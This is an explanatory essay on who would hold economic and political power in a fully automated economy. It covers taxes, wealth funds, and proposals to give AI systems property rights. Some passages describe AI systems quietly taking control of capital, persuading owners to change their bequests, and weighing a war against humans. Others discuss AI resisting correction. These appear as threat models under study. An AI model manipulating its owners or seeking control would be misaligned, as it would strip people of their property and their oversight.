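Still, these groups live in societies that depend on other people's work. A government that treated pensioners cruelly would anger their working children and everyone else who was paying in and expected a pension. Under full automation, nobody would have economic leverage to use on anyone else's behalf. The example shows that people can do well without being productive if they can vote and others care about them. It doesn't show whether their votes would still count if the government could safely ignore everyone.

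### Could people keep power by being able to disrupt?

Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress. They also think Drago and Laine's hope of keeping human labour economically necessary is unrealistic. But they argue that power can come from being able to destroy something as well as from being needed to produce it. AI could spread destructive power more widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses.

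They use exercise as a comparison. People used to stay fit because their jobs were physically hard. When the jobs changed, people could stay healthy by going to the gym instead of returning to the fields. In the same way, a society might deliberately give citizens enough disruptive power to demand a say in its laws, even after their work no longer gives them that power.

It is hard to find disruptive power that is both effective and safe. Trammell and Patel mention a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless someone pays him $100,000 a year. If a million people made that threat, paying them all would cost $100 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world income. But if each had a 0.01% chance a year of releasing a virus anyway, through madness or by accident, there would be about 100 releases a year. Any government would try to take the viruses away, and most citizens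 would want it to. Trammell and Patel hope for a much less dangerous form of power but don't say what it would be. One candidate is a device that lets citizens switch machines off.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Jan Kulveit answers that people would lose their power to disrupt along with their other power. Their share of capital would fall to zero, and so would their share of the useful capacity for violence. Their threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state. A dangerous weapon gives a person little leverage if much more capable machines can find and disable it first.

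Kulveit's claim about capital covers more than a few people owning everything. For example, a rich donor might leave a fortune to a foundation that AI systems run for the sake of science, with instructions to reinvest all its income. The foundation could grow indefinitely without paying or taking orders from anyone, even though every system in it did what the donor wanted.

In a later essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit cites Trammell's work as an example of economics that takes too much for granted. Owning something often means that a state or company has recorded it in a database, and the record matters only if someone with enough force upholds it. A forecast that people will keep their property for centuries therefore also assumes that governments and armies will uphold their ownership for that long.

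This is a good reason to doubt that people would keep disruptive power automatically, but they might still keep it by design. Goldstein and Salib note that new technology might make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to threaten a state. We don't know whether AI will favour the people hiding such weapons or the people looking for them. If it favours those hiding them, leaders and everyone else will have more to fear from citizens than they do now.

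### Do law and democracy depend on productive citizens?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law and institutions don't simply serve owners' interests. Plenty of evidence supports this. Governments have passed inheritance taxes, broken up monopolies and recognised unions despite protests from very rich people. Judges and civil servants have professional standards and careers of their own, and many would refuse to obey a billionaire even if doing so made economic sense for the country.

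But Krier thinks institutions can be vulnerable. He, Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond have described a "Despotic Leviathan", a state that AI makes too powerful for society to restrain. Drago and Laine borrow the idea.

They accept that institutions change slowly, but think incentives matter more in the long run. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and it dominated everyone else. Iron was cheap enough to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. This is a useful warning, but it concerns who could fight more than who owned the farms. It suggests that Krier's objection works better against owners with money than against owners with armies.

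Goldstein and Salib argue that most of the reasons for having a democracy would survive advanced AI. They concede that one reason, the wisdom of large groups, would weaken. Large groups of voters can be wiser than individuals because their errors tend to cancel out, but this matters less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. Democracy's ability to correct mistakes might matter more. Voters don't have to know which policy is best to see that things are going badly and replace the government. If people lived for centuries, being unable to remove a bad ruler would be much worse. A future with more kinds of minds would also contain more disagreement, so peaceful ways to compromise would matter more.

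They also think elected leaders would still have a reason to provide public goods, such as parks or clean air, which everyone can enjoy at once. Suppose a country of 1,000 people has a budget of $1,000. A leader who needs ten supporters to stay in power can give each of them $100, but one who needs 501 can give each only about $2. If the same budget could instead pay for clean air worth $5 to every resident, the first leader would hand out cash and the second would clean the air, whether or not the residents had jobs.

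Democracy requires leaders to need people's votes. If ten people in a society of 1,000 control all the police robots, a leader can ignore the other 990, even if the society still holds elections. Goldstein and Salib have good reasons for wanting democracy to continue, but few of these are reasons to expect that it will.

They do consider the possibility that AI will make revolt impossible, but reply that AI systems may have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. If those systems were poor, they might support taxing the rich and sharing the money. This might make life harder for a dictator, but it is a strange thing to rely on. The systems could easily demand the money for themselves, and a state whose AI soldiers might rebel for their own reasons would be dangerous for ordinary people too.

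### Who owns the machines and who commands the police

Spreading ownership would restore some of the influence that people stand to lose, but not all of it:

| What gives people influence | What could take it away | Would wide private ownership restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state needs to tax their income | Full automation with few owners | Partly: it could tax their dividends, but also seize their shares |
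| Employers need their work | Full automation | No |
| They can fund campaigns and newspapers | Concentrated ownership | Mostly |
| They can use AI that nobody can cut off | Few suppliers | Only if ordinary shareholders also had control |
| Soldiers and officials can refuse orders | Automation of the state | No |

Concentrated ownership by itself mainly threatens democracy through money. The owners could outspend everyone else in politics and bargain with a government that depended on their taxes. These problems are serious, but democracies already face milder versions of them. If people still ran the police, the courts and the army, a determined majority would have a reasonable chance of taxing the owners anyway.

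Automating the state is more dangerous, even if everyone owns the same amount. Suppose a government owned all the machines and paid every citizen an equal dividend. The Gini coefficient for income would be zero, but citizens would depend entirely on a government that needed nothing from them, as in an oil state that didn't even need oil workers. If robots also did the policing, people would have no obvious way to object when the government stopped paying dividends. Private ownership spread across many people would be safer, because a government that wanted to starve its critics would first have to take their property.

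*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* also argues that the danger comes from control of superintelligence rather than ownership. One possible safeguard is AI that refuses orders to violate people's rights, taking over the role of soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. But the AI would also have to resist later attempts to change it, so its designers might not be able to correct a mistake about which orders it should refuse.

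Norway had working institutions before it had oil money, and countries that found oil first have struggled to build them afterwards. Citizens who want a say in who commands automated police and soldiers would likewise do best to settle the rules early, while the government still needs people to do those jobs.

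## Would the owners be able to keep what they own?

The owners of an automated economy would depend on whoever commands the police and soldiers, just as everyone else would. Some people therefore argue that concentrated ownership wouldn't serve even the owners. A government could take their property, or the AI systems that run their companies could gradually come to hold or direct the capital.

### How a government could take an arms company

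In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti describes an automated economy as a pyramid. AI systems and robots do all the work at the bottom, the state enforces property rights at the top, and a very thin layer of owners sits in between. The AI systems can run the companies without the owners. The state doesn't need the owners either, because although aristocrats once supplied its officers, machines could now plan and fight its wars.

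If the government wanted the owners' planes and factories for a war and the owners went to court to stop it, Borretti expects it would arrest them and take their assets, since they have money but no army. In the example he imagines, the seizure changes only some entries in a government database. The next day, the AI chief executive of Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, notices that the private shareholders are gone and that generals and members of Congress fill the board, then goes back to building missiles.

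Seizing companies has usually done serious damage. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, gave the example of Russia in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of the country's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause. But people work less when they expect to lose what they earn, whereas an AI system that serves whoever owns it would do the same work for a new owner.

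Automation changes what a government can gain by seizing a company. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in profit and pays $30 million of it in tax. If seizing the company cut its profits by 80%, the government would get $20 million, less than it had collected in tax. If the machines kept running as before, it would get the whole $100 million. Other owners might stop investing for fear of being next, but the government could reinvest the profits itself.

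Oil companies already come close to this, because a well can produce oil whoever owns it. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. By the end of 2004 the state oil company Rosneft had acquired the main production business of his company, Yukos, and the business went on pumping oil.

Borretti says the crux is whether the rich control the state, and he thinks they have much less political power than people suppose. This is the weakest part of his argument. In 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, the Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave the mills back. The steel companies had no army either, but they were protected by a court that the president was willing to obey, and by officials and soldiers who would probably have hesitated if he had defied it.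 Borretti's scenario becomes much more plausible once machines have replaced such officials and soldiers.

### Why landowners fell behind

The owners could also lose their position without anybody stealing from them. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Over the next century or two, the landed aristocracy became a minor force in the economy, even though they had seemed ideally placed to own the factories and railways too.

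One reason is that the most valuable capital changed. Most of the growth came from new firms, and someone who owned farms didn't automatically own any part of a cotton mill. Landowners also knew less about the new businesses than the people who ran them. Suppose a field earns £100 a year as farmland, but a mill built on it would earn £500 a year before rent. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors could charge nearly £500 in rent. A landlord who knew only about farming and competed with others might charge £110, leaving the mill owner £390 to invest in another mill.

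AI systems could have the same advantage over human investors. They might understand new industries that their investors couldn't follow, and keep part of the gains because nobody would know how much to ask for. Index funds would help only partly, because a firm that pays for its own growth may never need to sell shares on a stock exchange.

The old owners would gradually lose their dominance if their capital grew even slightly more slowly than the economy. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year, but their capital grows by only 9% because newcomers keep some of the gains. The old owners' share then halves every 76 years, even though their wealth grows about 700-fold in that time.

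The history only partly fits the analogy. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up at least half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Some aristocrats became industrialists. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute built docks in Cardiff that helped make his family one of the richest in Britain. Others owned land where cities grew, and the Duke of Westminster's family is still extremely rich because of its London estate.

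Much of the later decline also had other causes. Cheap American grain pushed down farm rents from the 1870s, and a wider electorate led to heavier inheritance taxes. So the British aristocracy is a good example of a ruling class losing its lead, but only partly of investors failing to understand new technology.

The larger problem with the analogy is that AI systems, unlike mill owners, can't currently own anything, so whatever they earn belongs to a person or a company. If an investor misjudges a new AI business, the gains go to other people who own it. That could make a different group of people rich, but it wouldn't transfer any capital to the AI systems.

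### Holding property and directing it

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as legal persons who can hold assets. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues on economic grounds for keeping it that way by assigning an autonomous system's property to its human or corporate "parent". Property without a clear owner is hard to sell or borrow against, and nobody has much reason to maintain it.

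But an AI system could keep running after its legal owner dies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that does so for years by earning enough to pay for its own servers. Unless an heir or a court stepped in, it would be managing money on no one's behalf.

Living owners could lose control too. As *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* points out, the difference between managing someone's property and owning property can quickly disappear in practice. If an owner can't understand the accounts and approves every recommendation, the AI system effectively decides how much to pay out and reinvest.

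An AI system could also change what the owner wants. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to five-year-olds, whose parents can usually change their preferences, often just by pointing out consequences. A persuasive system might convince an owner to leave everything to an AI-run foundation. The owner's family would then lose the fortune even though everyone had respected the owner's property rights.

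Borretti thinks governments would lose control for a similar reason. People are slow and need sleep, so a country that lets AI make its military decisions has an advantage over one that waits for its leaders to decide. Officials who had just taken the owners' companies might soon be approving options that AI had written.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario called "peaceful disempowerment", in which people's share of the world's wealth and influence shrinks but AI systems neither attack them nor steal from them. This might be a very good outcome for an owner who wants a comfortable life, but one who wanted to own the economy in order to steer the future would have failed.

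### Whose orders would the machines follow?

Property rights have survived enormous changes in technology, which is decent evidence that law can adapt to new kinds of business. The law of contracts and companies governs Apple, for example, which lawyers in 1780 couldn't have imagined. But people were in charge of running every earlier technology, and no machine could negotiate with its owner. Past experience is therefore a good guide to whether owners would keep their property in an automated economy only if AI systems either do what people intend or have their own reasons to obey the law.

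Another reply is that reliably obedient AI would protect its owners. That deals with theft by the AI itself, but protection against a government depends on whom the AI obeys:

| What AI systems do | Could a government take the owners' capital? | Could the AI systems take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever legally owns them | Yes, by changing the legal owner | No |
| Obey their present owner, even against the law | Only by force | No |
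| Obey the law before any owner | Only by legal means, such as a new tax | Only if the law lets them own it |
| Pursue goals of their own | Perhaps, while it can still control them | Yes, if they are strong enough |

In Borretti's example, the government can take Raytheon easily because the company's AI is perfectly obedient. Owners would be safer with machines that stayed loyal to them personally. But a government could hardly tolerate a private citizen whose robots ignored the courts, and would have a strong reason to act before the robots became too powerful to defeat. AI that puts the law first would protect owners from a president acting alone, as the Supreme Court protected the steel companies, but not from a legislature that changed the law.

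### Would AI systems defend a legal order that benefits them?

If AI systems do have goals of their own, owners might be safer if the systems also had something to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers systems whose goals partly conflict with ours. Today a developer may switch off or retrain such a system at any time. A capable system would therefore have reason to attack first, and people who expected this would have reason to attack even sooner. Both sides would be better off if neither attacked, but neither could trust the other to hold back.

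Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems contract and property rights. A system could then, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use on its own projects. Each deal would make both sides a little richer, and a war between them would end all future deals.

Fighting is also wasteful. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than 40%. But if the AI would win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 2%, the AI could expect about 93% from fighting. Leaving aside the gains from trade, people could safely keep only about 7%.

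An AI that was certain to win without losing anything would have no reason to leave people anything, unless it still gained from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think comparative advantage could keep that trade going for a long time. Kulveit objects that a system able to copy itself gives up little by doing a job, so human labour might be worth almost nothing. In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told Filan that the proposal wasn't "one weird trick that solves AI risk" and that wages could fall too low to live on.

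*Against Coercion* (2026) emphasizes security more than trade. It proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of the computers they need and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If their existence were secure, a violent takeover would no longer be worth the risk. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right to exist would be enough by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it for ever.

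Assadi's version doesn't depend on people doing useful work. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next. He told Filan that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion. They don't, partly because each state would then worry about being next. AI systems might spare human owners for the same reason, since each system would expect newer ones to make it obsolete too.

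Filan replied that AI systems could exclude everyone who produces nothing. Assadi answered that every system will eventually produce nothing too. This assumes that AI keeps improving and that old systems can't upgrade themselves to keep up. The history of American settlers is also less reassuring than the Alaska example. They took Native Americans' land for generations while carefully protecting one another's, because they could easily tell whose land was likely to be taken next. AI systems could tell themselves apart from people at least as easily.

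Assadi's plan would also cost some owners a great deal. People could still own land, data centres and companies, but not AI systems, which would be free to demand wages. He compares this to the end of slavery. Shareholders who had bought into an AI company because it owned its models might see little difference between the plan and expropriation.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, suggest an arrangement that takes less from the owners. AI systems would run "A-corps", human-owned companies that could hold property and make contracts. Systems that benefited from the legal order would have a reason to join forces against one that attacked it. This works only if there are many systems and none could defeat the rest. An owner could also take all of an A-corp's money as dividends, leaving its AI managers with nothing to protect. So Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners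 might pay the managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. Arbel and colleagues add that voters could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, so even this defence of property relies on a working democracy.

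### Is self-interest enough to make owners share?

If owners can't defend their property or understand the machines that manage it, they have a selfish reason to want other people on their side. A government that needs votes will find it harder to take a company from 50 million shareholders than from seven founders. Britain's Conservative government sold shares in British Telecom to about two million people in 1984, and the Labour Party eventually dropped its plans to take the company back. But wide ownership gave only partial protection. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-off tax of about £5 billion on BT and other privatised companies.

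Whether sharing is worth it depends on what the owner wants. Suppose someone with $100 billion faces a 2% chance each year of losing everything, and sharing half the fortune would cut that chance to 0.5%. Ignoring growth, after 20 years they could expect to have about $67 billion if they kept everything and $45 billion if they shared. Sharing gives the higher expected amount only after about 46 years. But an owner who would be happy with $50 billion should share immediately, because it raises the chance of still having at least that much after 20 years from 67% to 90%.

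This assumes that one owner's decision changes the risk much. If a thousand equally rich owners face the same danger and only one shares, the yearly risk might fall from 2% to 1.9985%. Every owner would rather leave the sharing to the other 999. Self-interest is therefore a poor reason to expect voluntary gifts, though it could lead owners to support a law that makes them all share.

The reason is also weakest for the people whose support matters most. A pension saver or an investor without votes can't do much about expropriation except hope that the courts work. A founder who controls the best AI might do better by making a deal with the president, or by becoming too powerful for any government to challenge. And if a government no longer needed votes, 50 million shareholders would be as easy to rob as seven. So owners would have to support strong courts and elections along with wider ownership,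 and do it while those institutions could still restrain them as well. (Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership adds legal protections against expropriation, which would depend on the same institutions.)

Spreading shares does much less to stop AI systems from taking control of capital. Millions of small shareholders would find it even harder than a few large ones to notice that a company's AI managers were pursuing goals of their own. An owner worried mainly about that would be safer paying for safety research and independent inspectors than giving away stock.

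## Which plans would spread ownership, and what does each leave with the few?

Owners who wanted to share, or a government that wanted to make them, could choose among several plans. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main ones by how much control over capital they give citizens. The table starts with the plan that gives them least.

| Plan | Who receives the income | Who votes the shares | If the company moves abroad |
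|---|---|---|---|
| Giving by owners | Whomever the donors choose | The owners | Donors may continue or stop |
| Basic income | Every citizen, out of taxes | The owners | The state can tax only what the company still does there |
| Public wealth fund | The state, which may pay citizens | The state | The fund still gets its dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Citizens still get their dividends |
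| Capital with off switches | Citizens | Citizens, who can also stop the machines | The switches work only if they still reach the machines |

The order is approximate. A public fund with half the votes in a company can block a merger, while 100 million citizens who hold the same shares between them may never organise well enough to do so. Some governments might provide free food and housing instead of cash, but this wouldn't change who controls the capital.

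### Promises to give money away

Owners who give money away still hold all the votes in their companies. Their giving might be more dependable if the companies made binding promises before they had the money. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign contracts to give away part of any profits above an extremely high level, such as 1% of world output.

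That level is about $1.2 trillion today. If a company promised half of everything above it and then earned $2 trillion, it would give away $400 billion, or $50 for each person in the world. Companies might sign because they will probably never earn so much. But if one did, somebody would have to enforce the contract against what might be the richest organisation in history.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposes a fund that could start paying much sooner. The company would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approved, and the board could then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, the fund could hold 15% of the company after tenfold growth and 39% after thousandfold growth. Unlike a fixed pledge, the fund's stake could grow with the company's value, but the board could also decide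 to add nothing.

The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. It would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the public would have no vote on how it spent the money. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Together with earlier pledges, the fund would commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit.

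Trammell and Ho consider whether giving by rich owners could become a stable custom. Owners might refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't give, much as taxpayers today support a legal system that punishes tax cheats. But the owners could renegotiate the custom among themselves, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

### Taxes, and capital that leaves

A basic income turns the promise into law but leaves the shares with their present owners. To stop ownership from concentrating further, Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital. If a fortune grows by 9% a year while the economy grows by 6%, a yearly tax of about 2.75% of the fortune would keep its size relative to the economy constant, and a higher rate would reduce its relative size.

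They especially like taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. A 50% tax on one estate of $10 billion could give $50,000 each to 100,000 babies. Most people seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. An inheritance tax is therefore probably less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on the living.

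One country can't easily collect such taxes by itself, because capital moves more readily than people. Investors can get nearly the same effect as shipping machines abroad by building their next ones there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, the first raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the second. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests all the earnings, the second country will have twice as much capital as the first after about eight years. If capital earns 30%, this takes about a year and a half. The shift would be faster if machines wore out or became obsolete quickly.

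Today a factory also needs skilled workers nearby, which limits where investors can put it. Trammell and Patel point out that a fully automated factory could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

Tax havens would become harder to punish too. Most are now small countries that depend on access to large ones. But if capital grew by 30% a year in a haven and by 20% in a country of the same size that taxed it, the haven would have ten times as much capital after 29 years. It might then be able to threaten countries that wanted to sanction it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments detect cheating and make credible agreements, but they call this hope tenuous.

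Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad. But even a tax that took all the income from natural resources, about 5% of world income, would leave the owners of machines with their fortunes.

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. This would stop the most determined savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, though those savers could avoid the rule by moving. Governments could also make it easier for small investors to pool their money, or for fast-growing firms to list on a stock exchange. These changes would help only people with savings.

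### Half of every large AI company

A government that owns shares can collect its part of the profits even after the company has moved. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the US Treasury half of every large AI company. The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, chips, large models or advanced robots. A firm such as Google would first have to separate its AI business from its other businesses.

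Companies would pay the tax once, in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so a founder who had owned 10% would own 5%, as would a pension fund with the same stake. Leaving aside foreign shareholders, if the public fund then paid out its income equally to all Americans, the Gini coefficient for Americans' income from these companies would fall from about 0.9 to 0.45. People in other countries would get nothing from the fund.

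Sanders's office says the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and that paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026). The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But the bill leaves the payments up to Congress, which could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Congress could spend that money on things like healthcare and housing as well as direct payments, so the bill doesn't entitle anyone to a cheque.

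Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a dividend for decades, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depended on the annual budget. The dividends listed in the bill range from $3,284 in 2022 down to $1,000 in 2025.

The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that the fund can't both control AI companies and pay for public spending. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay very small dividends. To get $350 billion a year, the fund would have to make the companies pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That would leave the companies less to invest in growth. Without those payouts, the fund would have to sell shares and would lose votes.

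The conflict is gradual. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 24% after 14 years. If the companies' value grew by 10% a year, the remaining shares would still be worth almost twice as much as the original stake. So the fund could raise money for a long time, but only by giving up the control that Sanders wants it to have. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and slowing it down would presumably also reduce the shares' value.

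The bill has another problem that could be more expensive. Whenever a company issued more stock, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number of new shares for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the Treasury owns half of it, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The old private owners are left with $45 billion instead of $50 billion, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar the company raises.

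This would push companies towards borrowing or discourage them from investing. The government could avoid that by paying for half of each new share issue, as in the risk-sharing tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

### Who would vote the public's shares?

Sanders wants a seven-member commission to manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to approve them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for misconduct or neglect. Members couldn't own AI stock and would have to publish how they voted.

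The commission would also place directors on company boards, and those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. It couldn't use its votes to make competing companies coordinate.

Anthropic is a good example of how much control the bill would take from founders. The bill would give the Treasury half of each class of stock. Under a literal reading, the Treasury would get half of the 50.1% of general votes that come with the founders' special share, half of the other general votes, and half of the stock that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the directors.

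The Treasury would therefore have 50% of the general votes, and the special share would give the founders only about 25%. Neither side could win a majority alone. The founders would have much less control, but seven commissioners would cast half the votes in every large American AI company. The public could replace the commissioners only indirectly and slowly, through elections for president and Congress.

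The bill tries to stop companies from escaping it by moving their headquarters abroad. If an American AI company became part of a foreign one, but its old shareholders still owned most of the new company, the US would still treat it as American. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. An automated company might easily qualify, since it could build its next data centres there and would have few employees to move. But once the Treasury held the shares, it would keep them even if the company later moved.

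When Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It then had no number, committee or cosponsors, according to Columbia Gorge News. Democrats won both houses in November, so Sanders could reintroduce the bill to a friendlier Congress in January 2027, but he would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

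### Smaller stakes for the government

Trump also likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies, though he hasn't said how large they should be. His administration has bought into Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing firms (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but none existed when Sanders introduced his bill. When TIME asked him in October 2026 about taking a stake in AI companies, he said he might.

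OpenAI has called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to a passage quoted in Sanders's bill. Cameron reports that OpenAI suggested that it and other AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, but also cites a later news story that Altman had privately rejected such a plan. Anthropic has also proposed a wealth fund, and the bill quotes the company as wanting it to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. Cameron lists Dario Amodei's essay on AI policy among the industry's own proposals, along with OpenAI's industrial policy paper.

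A 5% stake would be worth about $700 billion if it covered the same companies as Sanders's bill. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $100. The existing owners would keep 95% of the income and, unless the stake came with special rights, nearly all the votes.

The US already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. This works much like a non-voting stake, except that a company can reduce the tax by moving profits abroad. A further 5% would therefore raise some more public revenue without changing who runs the companies.

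Zuckerman worries that a public stake might mainly help the companies. A government that owned part of them would lose money when it regulated them strictly or let foreign competitors in. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by $1 trillion, a government would lose $500 billion if it owned half of them and $50 billion if it owned 5%. This is a reason to separate the people who vote the public's shares from the people who write the safety rules. Sanders's plan creates a separate commission, but Congress would still decide the rules and how to spend the money.

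### Shares that belong to citizens

Universal basic capital would give citizens their dividends directly rather than through the state. Members of the Trump administration disagree about whether they prefer this or a wealth fund. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put shares in AI companies into Trump Accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025, with a $1,000 government deposit for those born from 2025 to 2028.

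A government could instead pay everyone a basic income and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give reasons why it might decide against this. People might save too little, especially if they are used to living on wages. The state can also do some things, such as investing in private firms, more cheaply than a small investor can.

The third reason is that if wide ownership makes a takeover by a few rich people less likely, it protects everyone, including people who own nothing. But one citizen among 100 million can't noticeably reduce that danger by buying a few voting shares, so most would sensibly choose cheaper shares without votes or spend the money.

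The same reasoning suggests that many people would sell the shares a government gave them. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Prices were rising very fast, many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few years later a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry. Rigged auctions in 1995 were also a major cause, so Russia's experience doesn't prove that vouchers must fail. But it is a good reason to restrict sales, or at least to stop people from selling their whole future income at once.

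If sales are restricted and the shares carry votes, this plan takes more from the few than the earlier ones, because citizens have the income and a property right that doesn't depend on next year's budget. But most citizens would probably let a fund manager vote for them, and a founder with special voting shares could outvote them anyway.

### Bostrom's company for the world

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, governments would make sure that people everywhere could buy shares, but wouldn't give them away. The version he works out most fully has one American company, AGI Corp, and no single foreign country could own more than perhaps 20% of it. Anyone could buy class A shares, with one vote each. Class B shares, with ten votes, and class C shares, with a thousand, might be limited to citizens of countries that accepted common rules for AI. Some class C shares could go to the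 founders.

The US would help AGI Corp stay ahead by giving it subsidies, limiting its rivals' access to chips and agreeing not to enforce antitrust law so that it could buy its competitors. A large lead would leave more time for safety. But taxpayers who owned no shares would help pay for a monopoly whose profits went to shareholders. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, in which competition would pass more of the gains to customers. He takes no position on which is better.

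Investors would need to believe that the US wouldn't take the company once it succeeded. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centres in several countries and keep some of its technology abroad. If many powerful people owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

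These protections would also make redistribution harder. A rule that stops a president from seizing AGI Corp to gain power would also stop Congress from taking half its shares for the public. Bostrom still allows for ordinary taxes, and has said the model is compatible with higher ones that don't approach 100%. He said this in reply to the cryptographer Wei Dai, who objected that the model would reward AI companies' leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction.

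### Does the Gini comparison hold up?

Bostrom defends the model partly by comparing Gini coefficients. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned a national AI project equally and nobody else had a share, the chance that exactly one of two people picked at random is American would be 2 × 0.042 × 0.958. In that case, their holdings would differ by one American's share, which is 1/0.042 times the world average. The average difference between two people's holdings is therefore 2 × 0.958 times the average holding. Dividing this by twice the average holding gives a Gini coefficient of 0.958, so Bostrom's figure of about 0.96 is right.

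The other side of Bostrom's comparison is less certain. The coefficient for the world's wealth was about 0.89 in 2022, and he raises this to between 0.90 and 0.92 for stocks because rich people own an especially large share of them. He argues that many governments would tax the shareholders, which would spread the benefits further.

A fairly small programme of foreign aid would make the national project about as equal as worldwide stockholding. If the American project paid 5% of its income equally to everyone in the world and divided the rest among Americans, its Gini coefficient would fall to 0.95 × 0.958, or 0.91. The aid would also reach people who can't afford stock. If AGI Corp were worth $10 trillion, an equal share for each person on earth would cost $1,250, which is more than a year's income for someone living on $3 a day. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious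 organisations could buy shares for such people.

The comparison also measures control poorly. Suppose 1% of AGI Corp's shares are class C, 9% are class B and 90% are class A. The holders of class C would receive 1% of the profits but cast about 85% of the votes. If those holders were a few founders, and people owned the other shares as unequally as they own stocks now, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. That is more unequal than the national project's 0.96, assuming all Americans had an equal say in it.

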